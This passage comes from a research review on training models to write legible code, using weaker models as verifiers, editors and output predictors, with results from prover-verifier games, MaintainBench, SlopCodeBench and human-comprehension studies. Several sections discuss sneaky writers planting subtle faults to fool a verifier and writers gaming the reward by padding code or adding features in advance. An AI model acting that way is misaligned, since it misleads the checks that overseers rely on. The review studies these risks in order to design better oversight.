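Both models trained for eight rounds by expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. Every protocol did at least modestly better on new problems than a verifier trained alone, and the two question protocols gained the most, around 11%. The researchers also sampled ten verdicts per program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong all ten times. There were fewest of these when the verifier questioned two provers.

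The comparison probably overstates the protocols' advantage over the lone verifier. The lone verifier began by rejecting too often, so most of its successful attempts were rejections, and training on them made it reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its average accuracy rose a lot, while the protocols' accuracy changed little.

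Besides the counterexample given earlier, they have a theoretical objection to the single-message game. Anil and colleagues' proof requires a perfect verifier, which can only settle questions whose "yes" answer has a short proof that it can check. There may be no short proof that a program works on every input. A verifier that can ask questions and tolerates a small chance of error can, in theory, settle a much larger class of questions.

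Their other complaint is about averages. A reader that is right about 99% of programs may still accept every program with one rare kind of fault. Its average error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same line between a limit on false acceptance that holds for every prover and an average over a set of tasks. In the question game that Hammond and Adam-Day analyse, the verifier's loss is

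loss = worst error on correct programs + worst error on faulty programs

They prove that, when the verifier commits first, a strategy pair is an approximate equilibrium of this game if and only if it is a valid proof system, meaning that its two error rates add up to less than 1. The experiment on code didn't train for this worst-case loss, so it tests the protocols more than the theorem.

For legible code, a single message still seems the better choice, because if the program is the only message, whatever convinces the reader has to be in the program. Hammond and Adam-Day's provers argued about programs that someone else had written, so training could improve the arguments but not the code. A writer that could answer questions about its own program would have less reason to make the program clear, and its answers may not be available to someone who has to read the code a year later.

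### How accurate small verifiers are

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The verifier saw two to five programs that the same model had written for one problem, and had to pick the only correct one without running any. These are the results for the training method that did best on average:

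| Programs to choose from | Guessing | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 32% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Written by stronger models | 32% | 46% | 67% | 84% |
| Wrong ones pass 70–90% of tests | 32% | 41% | 53% | 67% |
| Edited to mislead the verifier | 32% | 41% | 65% | 84% |

Verifiers scored only a few points lower on code from stronger models, which is encouraging for using a weaker model to check a stronger one's code. Nearly correct programs, the kind a sneaky model would write, were much harder to verify.

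The training method mattered as much as size. Verifiers that gave only brief reasoning averaged 35% at the smallest size and 54% at the largest. Training them to reason for up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) raised these averages to 44% and 81%. Training on a fixed set of earlier answers instead of fresh attempts lowered the smallest verifier's score by 23 points and the largest's by 7. Leaving out wrong answers lowered scores by about 13 points at every size.

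In a more practical test, the verifiers chose one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 new problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing by running the programs solved 26.2%. The best verifier solved 24.8%, which is 87% of the improvement that running the programs gave over random choice.

These are good results for selecting programs, but they don't show that the verifiers would reward legible code. A verifier that can use thousands of tokens can work out `(m + 9) // 12` for every month and then accept the formula as readily as the loop. This also takes a lot of compute, since reading 80,000 programs at 16,000 tokens each would use 1.28 billion tokens.

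On short functions, current models hardly need special training. The six models Farrag tested, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 1.0% of faulty ones when asked only for a verdict. When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs that the original scoring labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% for the models in Jin and Chen's study with the same prompt and scoring. On the checked programs with corrected labels, the rate for Farrag's models was 5.9%.

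A reader this accurate would score nearly all correct short functions alike, so the reward needs harder programs or a weaker reader.

### What the reader should have to answer

Asking the weaker model for only a verdict takes the least compute, and the verdict's probability gives a graded score. But a model that guesses is right half the time, and one that has learned to recognise a sneaky style can do better without checking the code.

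Asking the weaker model where the fault is makes a lucky correct verdict much less likely. The designer can check the answer because they know which line the sneaky writer changed. Farrag used models as judges, and they judged that 99.5% of explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect, so those rejections were seldom lucky. However, asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by about two percentage points and barely changed false acceptances. Someone or something also has to grade a written explanation, and a fault may have more than one reasonable location.

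A failing input is easier to grade. Claude Haiku rejected one of Farrag's programs, a function for the greatest common divisor, by tracing `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showing that the next call repeated the same arguments. A computer can check a claim like this by running the program and a reference solution on the input. If the specification allows only one answer and the results differ, at least one of the two is wrong, even if the program passed every hidden test. If the results match, the reader's objection was unfounded.

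A correct program is hard to score because it has no failing input for the reader to name. Hammond and Adam-Day note a related asymmetry in their debates, where one side only had to point to a single bad line while the other had to defend every line. To score a correct program, the designer can plant a different fault in each of several copies, mix in the unchanged original, and set S to the share of cases in which the reader either names a failing input or correctly says there is none.

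Some failing inputs are easy to guess. For example, 29 February is an obvious first test for a date function, and it exposes the fault in the formula. The reader should therefore also have to state what the program returns. For 1 February 2023 it returns 30, which is hard to predict without working through the code.

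## Rewarding code that a weaker model can modify

Code that a reviewer understands and approves can still be hard to change. Researchers can reward code that is easy to change by having the weaker model edit it and then testing the result.

### From program to score

1. The writer produces a program, and a computer runs the original tests. A program that fails them goes no further.
2. The computer draws a change request that the writer has not seen.
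3. The weaker model receives the program and the request, but no tests, and edits the program.
4. The computer runs new tests for the requested behaviour and old tests for everything that should stay the same.
5. The weaker model makes several fresh attempts. S is the share that pass both sets of tests.

The old tests catch edits that satisfy the request by breaking something else. If a request requires changing old behaviour, the designer has to remove the tests that conflict with it.

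*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trained a model to write code-review comments, with one reward based on how well a second model could turn each comment into a code change. The comments became easier for the second model to implement, but the training did not change the code under review.

### One rule or two

Suppose the writer has to supply both `days_in_month` and `day_of_year`, and two designs pass the original tests. In one, `day_of_year` is the loop that calls `days_in_month`, so the length of February appears only once in the program. In the other, `day_of_year` is the formula with 275 in it, which has its own leap-year rule.

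The change request is to follow the Swedish calendar for 1712, when February had 30 days. In the loop design, two new lines at the top of `days_in_month` correct both functions:

```python
    if year == 1712 and month == 2:
        return 30
```

In the formula design, the reader must also correct `day_of_year`. Its variable `k` is 30 minus the number of days in February, so it should be 0 for 1712. If the reader edits only `days_in_month`, 1 March 1712 remains day 61 instead of 62, and the new tests fail. The old tests check that 1 March is still day 60 in 2023.

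Suppose the weaker model makes eight attempts at each design:

| Design | Pass the new tests | Pass both sets | S | Reward with λ at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 7 | 7 | 0.875 | 1.44 |
| Formula | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.19 |

Training now favours the loop. If these rates are the true ones and each design gets only one attempt, the loop would score higher only 55% of the time. The designs would tie 41% of the time, and the formula would score higher 5% of the time.

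Another request might not distinguish between the designs. For example, a reader asked to return the result as text, such as "2023-060", can format the number without changing the calculation. Each program therefore needs several requests.

### Choosing the requests

The closest existing measure is MaintainBench, from *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025). It is built from more than 500 Python problems. A fixed model, usually GPT-4o-mini, modifies programs that other models wrote. Each request is to add a feature, change the interface or data structure, or add error handling. GPT-4o drafted the requests, solutions and tests, and people corrected the cases where a solution failed its tests.

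Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, wrote 33 requests to compare clean and messy versions of the same software. Each request described a change by its visible behaviour and never named a file or function, so it suited both versions. They also checked that a reference solution passed the hidden tests on both versions and that the unmodified code failed them.

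The check on unmodified code matters even more in training, because a writer could earn reward by adding features before anyone asks for them. If any program in a group already satisfies a request, the designer can drop that request for the whole group.

The model writing the code must not see the change requests, because it could then make the changes in advance or add a switch that turns them on. Even hidden requests become predictable if they come from a small pool. For example, if many ask for a new file format, the model may learn to put a plug-in system for file formats into every program. Leaving one kind of request out of training, such as changes to the data structure, and then testing on it would show whether the code has become easier to change in general.

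Every program in a group should be tested on the same requests, so that a hard request lowers all the scores alike. But the writer learns nothing from a request that the reader always or never completes. In Trivedi and Schmitt's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on both versions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed too few for a useful comparison. A pilot on ordinary programs could identify requests that the reader completes about half the time.

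### Faults can look like poor legibility

The results on MaintainBench show why programs should pass their tests before anyone modifies them. These figures are the share of problems with at least one passing program in five attempts:

| Who wrote the original program | Original problem | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 48.5% |
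| Qwen-Plus | 56% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 59.5% |
| MaintainCoder, using GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 50.5% |

Among the six plain models, those that did better on the original problems mostly did better after the change too, so much of the apparent difference in maintainability may really be in correctness. MaintainCoder, a set of prompted agents that plan a program's structure before writing it, is the exception. It matched GPT-4o on the original problems but scored 11 points higher after the change. The structure of its programs probably helped, though Wang and colleagues did not limit the comparison to programs that worked before the change.

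Edits to MaintainCoder's programs came to 29% of the original code, compared with 140% for programs from plain GPT-4o-mini. But those edits were slightly larger in lines (19 against 17), so the percentage is low mainly because MaintainCoder's programs are longer. Rewarding small percentage changes would therefore encourage models to pad their code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* separates the effects of faults and legibility more cleanly. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Over 1,996 pairs, the agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

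Most of that gap came from faults in the inherited code. In 68% of cases the agent's own code already failed earlier tests, and agents rarely fixed those failures. When the inherited code passed its tests and did not already do the next task, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, also required the first program to pass its tests. They deleted the bodies of functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them. The same agent then worked on a further task, starting from either its own version or the human one. It still did worse with its own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

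Standard measures of the first program's complexity did not predict these failures. Failures were more likely when the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. The tests had missed this difference, which is in the code's behaviour rather than its legibility.

Both studies suggest that faults in code affect a capable agent more than style does. A modification reward may therefore teach the writer to be careful with untested behaviour, which is useful but isn't the aim. To reduce this effect, the designer can run the programs in a group on unusual inputs, such as month 13, and compare only those whose outputs agree.

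### Whether code that suits people suits models

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked whether models make safer edits to code that scores well on a measure built for people. The measure, CodeHealth, runs from 1 to 10 and falls when code has problems such as deep nesting or complicated conditions. A score of 9 or more counts as healthy. The researchers took 5,000 working Python solutions to programming contest problems, half of them healthy, and asked models to refactor them, that is, to improve the code without changing what it does. Then they ran the tests again:

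| Model | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The differences are significant for the first five models but not for Sonnet or the agent Claude Code, though the researchers tested those two on only 1,000 files. Claude Code also made mostly cosmetic changes, such as renaming variables, so it had fewer chances to break anything. The pattern fits the idea that weaker models are more sensitive to code quality.

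However, the healthy and unhealthy files solved different problems, and harder problems may lead to both messier code and riskier edits. Each model had only one attempt per file. CodeHealth, file length and the model's uncertainty together predicted broken files only slightly better than chance (0.54 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5). Contest code is also unusual. Two of the authors work for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth.

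Trivedi and Schmitt avoided the main confound by comparing versions of the same software. They used six pairs of repositories and ran each task ten times per version. Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made little difference to the pass rate.

Even a strong link between CodeHealth and safe edits would show only that code with features people like is easier for models to edit. The reward depends on the reverse, that whatever makes a model's edits succeed also helps people.

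### Why the reward is slow and noisy

Asking the weaker model to modify code takes more computing than asking it for a short answer or a verdict, because it has to write code that must then be tested. Running tests already slows ordinary training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* found that replacing tests with static checks cut training time by up to half for some models.

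Eight attempts at each of 80,000 programs make 640,000 edits. This is feasible for short functions. On the larger programs in SlopCodeBench, the cheapest of 15 models cost about $0.20 per extension. At that price, the edits would cost $128,000. A team could instead score a sample of programs, or use modification only as an occasional test.

The noise is harder to avoid. If a reader's true success rates on two programs are 65% and 55%, it takes about 190 attempts at each program for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

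Measuring effort might reveal differences that don't appear in success rates. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Sonnet used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code and revisited already edited files 34% less often. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests written by agents, and estimated that agents' review cost per finding was 30% to 42% lower for typical healthy code than for unhealthy code of the same size.

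But effort also varies a lot. Ten runs of one task on the same code used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens. Across tasks, the cleaner version used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more.

### Judging structure, and extending code repeatedly

A designer could check a program's structure directly instead of having a weaker model edit it. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ projects, each testing one aspect of maintainability, such as reusing existing code or limiting the dependencies between modules. Hidden tests check behaviour, and separate hidden checks look for the intended structure. Across 23 combinations of model and set-up, the average success rate was 36.2%. In 13.3% of all results, the code passed the behaviour tests but failed the structure checks.

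One task is to extend a function called `add` to new types of number. Of the 23 systems, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, and the structure check rejected this because a single general definition would cover them all. These checks reflect their designers' views about good code, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether people find the approved version easier to change.

A hidden request could test this view by asking for one more type. The separate copies need only one more line, which almost any reader would get right. The general definition needs no change, so a rule that drops any request some program already satisfies would drop this one. The rule was meant to discourage unnecessary features, but here it would also discard evidence of a good design.

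A poor design may cause problems only after several changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs across 36 problems, each with three to eight stages (196 in total). One problem starts as a search tool for Python files, then adds other languages and later a search for structural patterns. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

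The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. Complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5%. Because the same agent wrote the code and extended it, these figures reflect both the quality of the code and the agent's skill at extending it.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid common kinds of bad code. With GPT-5.5, the share of complexity in the most complicated functions fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt may have distracted the agent from the task. Still, code that scored better on complexity was not easier for the agent to extend successfully.

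A training reward could also use a chain of requests, but this would take more compute, and an early mistake by the reader could spoil every later score. Starting each request from the writer's original program keeps mistakes from carrying over, but it can't show how well a design holds up as changes accumulate.

### Code that people could repair

The closest experiment that measured how people performed is in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues split faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask, and measured how well people could repair them.

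They defined the value of a decomposition as the area under a curve that shows the share of tests passed over the course of the repair:

value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a program starts by passing 40% of its tests and T is 30 minutes. If someone repairs it fully after 10 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the repair takes 20 minutes, the value is 18, so the measure rewards speed as well as success.

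The signal came from programmers, who repaired programs that models had split in different ways and explained what had helped or hindered them. The researchers chose just five pairs of decompositions from these records, each with a more helpful and a less helpful one, and put them into prompts as examples. GPT-4 used the examples to criticise new decompositions, revise them and pick the best. The researchers left reinforcement learning to future work.

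Thirty programmers worked a total of 177 hours. On 30 test problems, non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63.3% of the decomposed ones, while experts fully repaired 56.7% and 90%. With the decomposed programs, non-experts worked 3.3 times as fast and experts 2.4 times as fast.

A simple rule that moved every loop and condition into its own function produced the lowest complexity scores but did not help people effectively. When people compared two decompositions without repairing them, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 with the examples picked it 78.1% of the time.

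These large gains show that changing a program's structure can help people work with it. However, some of the benefit may come from the written descriptions, and the instructions encouraged people to use the modular structure. Wen and colleagues also did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

The experiment hints that a weaker model's success could replace the human signal, but does not show it. When GPT-4 tried to repair 120 of its own programs, it ended with 22 correct from the originals, 20 from the simple rule, 23 from ordinary decomposition and 26 from the decomposition based on human repairs. The decomposition based on human repairs also worked best for people, and the simple rule helped neither people nor GPT-4. But the differences are only a few programs, and GPT-4 was repairing its own work instead of a stronger model's. An easy next step would be to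 give the same programs to several small models and check whether their success tracks people's repair times.

### Changing code without understanding it

A reader can often change code that it doesn't understand. To meet the Swedish request, it could leave the formula as it is and add a day to every result after February 1712:

```python
return 275 * m // 9 - k * ((m + 9) // 12) + d - 30 + (y == 1712 and m > 2)
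```

This gives the right answer for every date, but the weaker model only has to know what the function returns, not what 275 or `k` means. It could also replace the formula with a loop. Either way, the formula would score well without being legible.

The designer can detect rewriting by giving the weaker model the problem statement and the request but no program. If the model succeeds as often as it does with the program, the designer learns nothing about the code from that request. Requests to repair a fault are harder to satisfy by rewriting, because the weaker model usually has to find the fault first. However, it can still add a special case for an input that fails.

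People can also extend code they understand poorly, as the agent users in the study by Balepur and colleagues did.

A failed edit is also ambiguous, since a small model may understand a program and still write faulty code. The designer can test understanding separately by having the reader predict a few of the original program's outputs. If the predictions are right but the edit fails, the reader probably has trouble writing code. If the edit works but the predictions are wrong, the reader probably patched the program without understanding it, and the writer should get no credit for legibility.

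## Choosing the weaker model: whose difficulties match people's

The weaker model's success can stand in for people's understanding only if the model struggles with the same code that people do. Being small doesn't guarantee this. A small model may correctly handle operator precedence, which programmers often get wrong, but fail on a misleading name that most people would see through.

Several studies have given models and people the same code. How closely the models' difficulties match people's depends on the model, the measure of difficulty and the people tested.

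### Surprise at confusing code

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared how hard short pieces of Java were for a model to predict with programmers' brain responses to the same code. The study used 72 pairs of snippets. One snippet in each pair contained an atom of confusion, a small piece of valid code that misleads many programmers, and the other did the same job more plainly. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` uses the value of `V1` and then increases it by one, while the plain version does this in two statements.

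The researchers measured the model's surprise at each token by its perplexity:

perplexity = 1 / (probability the model gave that token)

In one confusing snippet, perplexity inside the atom peaked at 555, meaning the model had given that token a 1 in 555 chance. In the same place in the plain version, perplexity peaked at 1.

The brain data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 programmers worked out what code snippets would output while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Abdelsalam and colleagues looked at the signal from the front of the head between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a programmer's eyes landed on the relevant code. During that time, the signal rises when people read something unexpected but plausible.

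The atoms were harder for the model to predict than the plain code. Among the confusing snippets, atoms that were harder to predict also tended to produce stronger brain responses (a correlation of 0.47). Among the plain snippets, the correlation was only 0.05.

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, has 32 billion parameters, so it is not a weak model. But the researchers got very similar results from five models with 1.3 to 9 billion parameters. They also cite work on ordinary language in which models above a certain size matched people less well. A smaller code model might therefore match programmers better, but the researchers did not test this.

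The result for plain code is discouraging for training, because a competent writer already uses few atoms of confusion. In a second analysis, the researchers used peaks in perplexity to choose which regions to compare, and the correlation in plain snippets was a more hopeful 0.31. But they had filtered out regions that consisted of names or types, so this result doesn't cover naming.

Surprise is also different from failure. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten confusing C++ patterns. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), GitHub Copilot (running Claude Haiku 4.5) and Gemini Flash 3.5 predicted the outputs of five samples per pattern, with and without the pattern. The pattern that lowered scores the most was an unusual way of writing numbers. In C++, `013` means 11, because a leading zero marks base eight. ChatGPT's score fell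 from five out of five to two, and Copilot's from five to four.

Operator precedence, the comma operator and increments such as `V1++` confuse people but made no difference to any of the models. ChatGPT and Copilot also explained 20 samples per pattern, nearly always correctly, whether or not the pattern was present. A reward based on explanations from models like these would barely discourage confusing patterns. The pilot is small (a drop from five to two has a p-value of 0.17), and its models are stronger than most designers would choose as a weaker reader.

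Surprise may still be useful as a measurement. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, predicted people's readability ratings with a formula that combines 11 measurements. Four describe the text, such as the length of the longest line, and two measure how closely the names and operations are related in meaning. The other five measure a small code model's surprise at particular things, such as new names, constants and assigned values. The main version used a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

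Wang and Barr tested the formula on six collections with 1,100 rated samples in total, each time predicting the ratings in a collection that they had left out when fitting it. These are the average correlations with people's ratings:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.638 |
| Formula without the small model's surprise | 0.545 |
| Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a rating | 0.537 |
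| Formula without the text measurements | 0.475 |

A small model's surprise adds information, but simple measurements of the text add more. Using a different small model changed the result very little, with the average ranging from 0.617 to 0.638 across 15 combinations of models. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used all six collections to choose the 11 measurements.

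One sample, which resembles the one-line `days_in_month`, works out the day of the week using month offsets encoded in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest score. Four older readability formulas ranked it as more readable than at least 74% of the samples, while the new formula classified it as hard to read. The ratings don't measure whether the developers understood the code.

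### Wrong answers about the same programs

Comparing which programs people and models get wrong is more relevant to the reward. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the outputs of 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Each function had five versions that behaved identically. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the same 100 versions to seven models, using 21 prompts.

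These are the shares of correct predictions for the students and the two most accurate models:

| Version | Students | SmolLM3-3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 45.0% | 63.8% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 34.2% | 51.8% |
| Scrambled control flow | 34.1% | 37.6% | 57.0% |
| Meaningless names and scrambled control flow | 31.1% | 33.0% | 56.2% |

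Scrambling the control flow means cutting a function into pieces and adding code to decide which piece runs next. This lowered the students' scores more than bad names did. For both models, misleading names had a larger effect than scrambling alone. They lowered the models' scores by 11 to 12 percentage points and the students' by only about two. If a writer were trained with one of these models as its reader, the reward would probably put too much weight on accurate names and too little on simple control flow.

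The versions' order of difficulty for SmolLM3-3B was still close to their order for the students. In nine of the ten possible pairs of versions, the one that was harder for the students was also harder for SmolLM3-3B. For the larger and more accurate DeepSeek model, this was true of seven pairs.

Le and colleagues also calculated how well each model's accuracy on individual tasks matched the students':

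| Model | Type | Average success | Correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Reasoning | 4% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 59% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reasoning | 39% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | 5% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Coding | 12% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction | 18% | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Coding | 11% | 0.02 |

All four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, matched the students to a statistically significant degree, but the coding and instruction models did not. These results suggest that a model trained specially for code is not the natural choice of reader.

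Chance probably lowered all the correlations. Judging from their percentages, the students gave about 600 answers in total, or six per version. If the versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, even a model that matched people perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.75.

Phi-4 Mini's difficulties match people's best, but it would make a poor reader because it almost never succeeds. If a training group contains eight programs and the reader answers one question about each, a reader with a 5% success rate gets all eight wrong 66% of the time, and the writer learns nothing from that group. Asking more questions helps, but many are needed. If a clearer program raises the reader's success from 5% to 10%, it takes 220 attempts at each program for the gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with 20 attempts for a rise from 30% to 60%.

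A better prompt can raise the accuracy of some of these models. When the prompt asked for line-by-line tracing and included a worked example, Phi-4 Mini averaged 41% and Qwen3-0.6B averaged 33%. About two in five of all Phi-4 Mini's correct answers came with that prompt. But the prompt may also change which programs a model finds hard. With it, Qwen3-0.6B was right on 25% of the original functions and 50% of the most heavily disguised ones, the reverse of the students' pattern. Each figure covers only 20 functions, so this could be chance, but a designer should measure again how well the model's difficulties match people's, using the exact prompt that training will use.

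The reader model also needs enough tokens to reason before it answers. The two most accurate models did far worse when a prompt strictly limited the length of their replies. In a second set of tests, correct answers averaged more than 900 tokens. At that length, making ten predictions for each of 80,000 programs would take over 700 million tokens.

Le and colleagues highlight one human pattern that no model reproduced. The students with the most programming experience did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original code (40.5%). They suggest that experienced readers rely more on structure than on names. But the percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, and with so few answers, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points. The models' failure to reproduce this pattern is therefore only weak evidence that their difficulties differ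 from people's.

### Which people the models resemble

All the participants in the obfuscation study were students, while most code reviewers are professionals. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* uses 444 evaluations of Java methods by 63 students and professionals.

Besides the participants' multiple-choice questions, the researchers tried three other signs, or proxies, that a model understands a method. These rely on summaries, of which each model wrote 50 per method. This table gives the range for all four proxies across nine models:

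| Sign that the model understands the method | F1 score | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| It answers questions correctly | 17.6–72.7% | 46.6–58.6% |
| Its summaries agree with one another | 65.7–72.3% | 46.1–52.8% |
| Its summaries resemble a stronger model's | 25.9–72.7% | 48.2–58.4% |
| A stronger model judges its summaries correct | 0–72.6% | 38.1–55.0% |

Separation measures how well a proxy distinguishes the methods people understood from the rest, and guessing would score 50%. Labelling every method "understandable" gives an F1 score of 72.6%, and no combination of model and proxy beat that by more than 0.1 points. The test of whether summaries agree could hardly have done better, because the researchers set its threshold so that about 90% of methods would pass. A model can also pass this test by giving the same wrong summary every time.

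The study shows little about the effect of model size, because nearly all the open models had between 13 and 15 billion parameters. More capable models did not reliably match people more closely. On the questions, GPT-3.5 scored 72.7% and GPT-4 scored 65.3%. Two models trained for code, StarCoder2-15B and CodeLlama-13B, did worst.

The F1 scores don't establish the researchers' conclusion that models match professionals most closely, followed by doctoral students, master's students and undergraduates. When the test was whether a model's summaries resembled a stronger model's, seven of the nine models had identical scores: 59.2% for undergraduates, 65.4% for master's students, 76.9% for doctoral students and 86.4% for professionals. Labelling every method "understandable" would produce those scores if undergraduates understood about 42% of the methods and professionals about 76%, so the scores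 rise because professionals understood more of the code.

The separation scores are better evidence. They stayed near 50% or varied without a clear pattern for students, but for professionals they reached 70.6% when the researchers compared Qwen2.5-14B's summaries with a stronger model's, and 74.3% when they compared its summaries with one another. GPT-4o reached only 58.6% on the first comparison, so the most capable model wasn't the best match. But these are the highest values across many thresholds, and only 13 participants were professionals. Le and colleagues found no reliable difference between students with different amounts of experience.

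The researchers tested whether it helps to tell the reader model whom to act like, as a designer might do to get code that beginners can read. Starting prompts with phrases such as "You are a bachelor's student" did not reliably help. On the questions, GPT-3.5's F1 score for undergraduates rose from 63.6% to 69.7%, but when it played a senior engineer, its score for professionals fell from 86.7% to 71.9%. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed.

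*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem outside programming. It tested how well more than 20 models could estimate the difficulty of questions for students in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. Strong performance on the questions often made the estimates worse, and telling a model to act at a student's level did not make it simulate that student's limits. Using a weaker model seems more promising than prompting a strong one to act weaker, though none of these studies found a model that clearly matches beginners.

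### How much the choice changes the ranking

If all weak models ranked code in the same way, a designer could pick the cheapest. Roytburg and colleagues offer some evidence that weak models rank alike, although they studied reasoning about mathematics, science and logic instead of code. They scored each reasoning model by the weak reader's average accuracy when it continued that model's unfinished reasoning.

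The two reader models whose rankings nearly matched had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. A third, with 7 billion parameters, also produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96. The rankings varied more with the subject matter than with the reader model.

However, these rankings compare models by their averages over thousands of problems. A training reward has to compare several programs that one writer produced for the same problem. Two readers could agree about which model writes the clearest code on average and still disagree about most of those within-problem comparisons.

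Length explains part of the agreement. Longer reasoning generally helped the weaker models more (a correlation of 0.68). When the researchers removed the part of each score that length could predict, the new ranking still correlated with the old one at 0.73, so the scores reflected more than length.

Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were right. In mathematics, when a small model flagged reasoning as wrong, it was more often correct if the reasoning came from a model with a high score. The correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. In graduate-level science, the same adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.77 to −0.09. The researchers attribute this to the small models lacking the necessary facts. A reader of code could have the same trouble with an unfamiliar library, however clear the program is.

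The most accurate models tended to score low, though not consistently. The two most accurate came 11th and 9th, but the next two came 1st and 3rd. Ranking each of the 12 models once, by its overall results, gives a correlation of only −0.17 instead of the reported −0.39. A correlation that weak could easily arise by chance with so few models.

The researchers' results suggest that the choice of weak reader may matter less than one would expect for broad comparisons. But the researchers did not train any model to raise these scores or ask people to follow the reasoning, so the results don't show that rewarding a reader's success would help people, or even other models.

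### A procedure for choosing the reader

No model has a good enough record to be the default choice, so a designer should test several before training starts:

1. Choose the audience, such as professional reviewers or students, and collect the human data from that group.
2. Collect pairs of programs that do the same thing in different ways, and measure how often people predict each one's outputs correctly.
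3. List candidate readers from several model families, including small reasoning models. Fix the prompt and the length limit that training will use.
4. Drop any candidate that succeeds on fewer than about 20% or more than about 80% of the writer's ordinary programs.
5. For each pair, check whether the candidate does better on the same version as people do.
6. Check whether the agreement remains after allowing for length.
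7. Confirm the winner on pairs that played no part in choosing it, and keep a good candidate from another family as the held-out reader.

Agreement on pairs matters because the reward compares programs for the same problem. A correlation across different functions can come from differences that the writer can't change. In the obfuscation study, for example, the students and the DeepSeek reasoning model both did better on Python than on JavaScript, which would raise their correlation even if they disagreed about every pair of versions in the same language.

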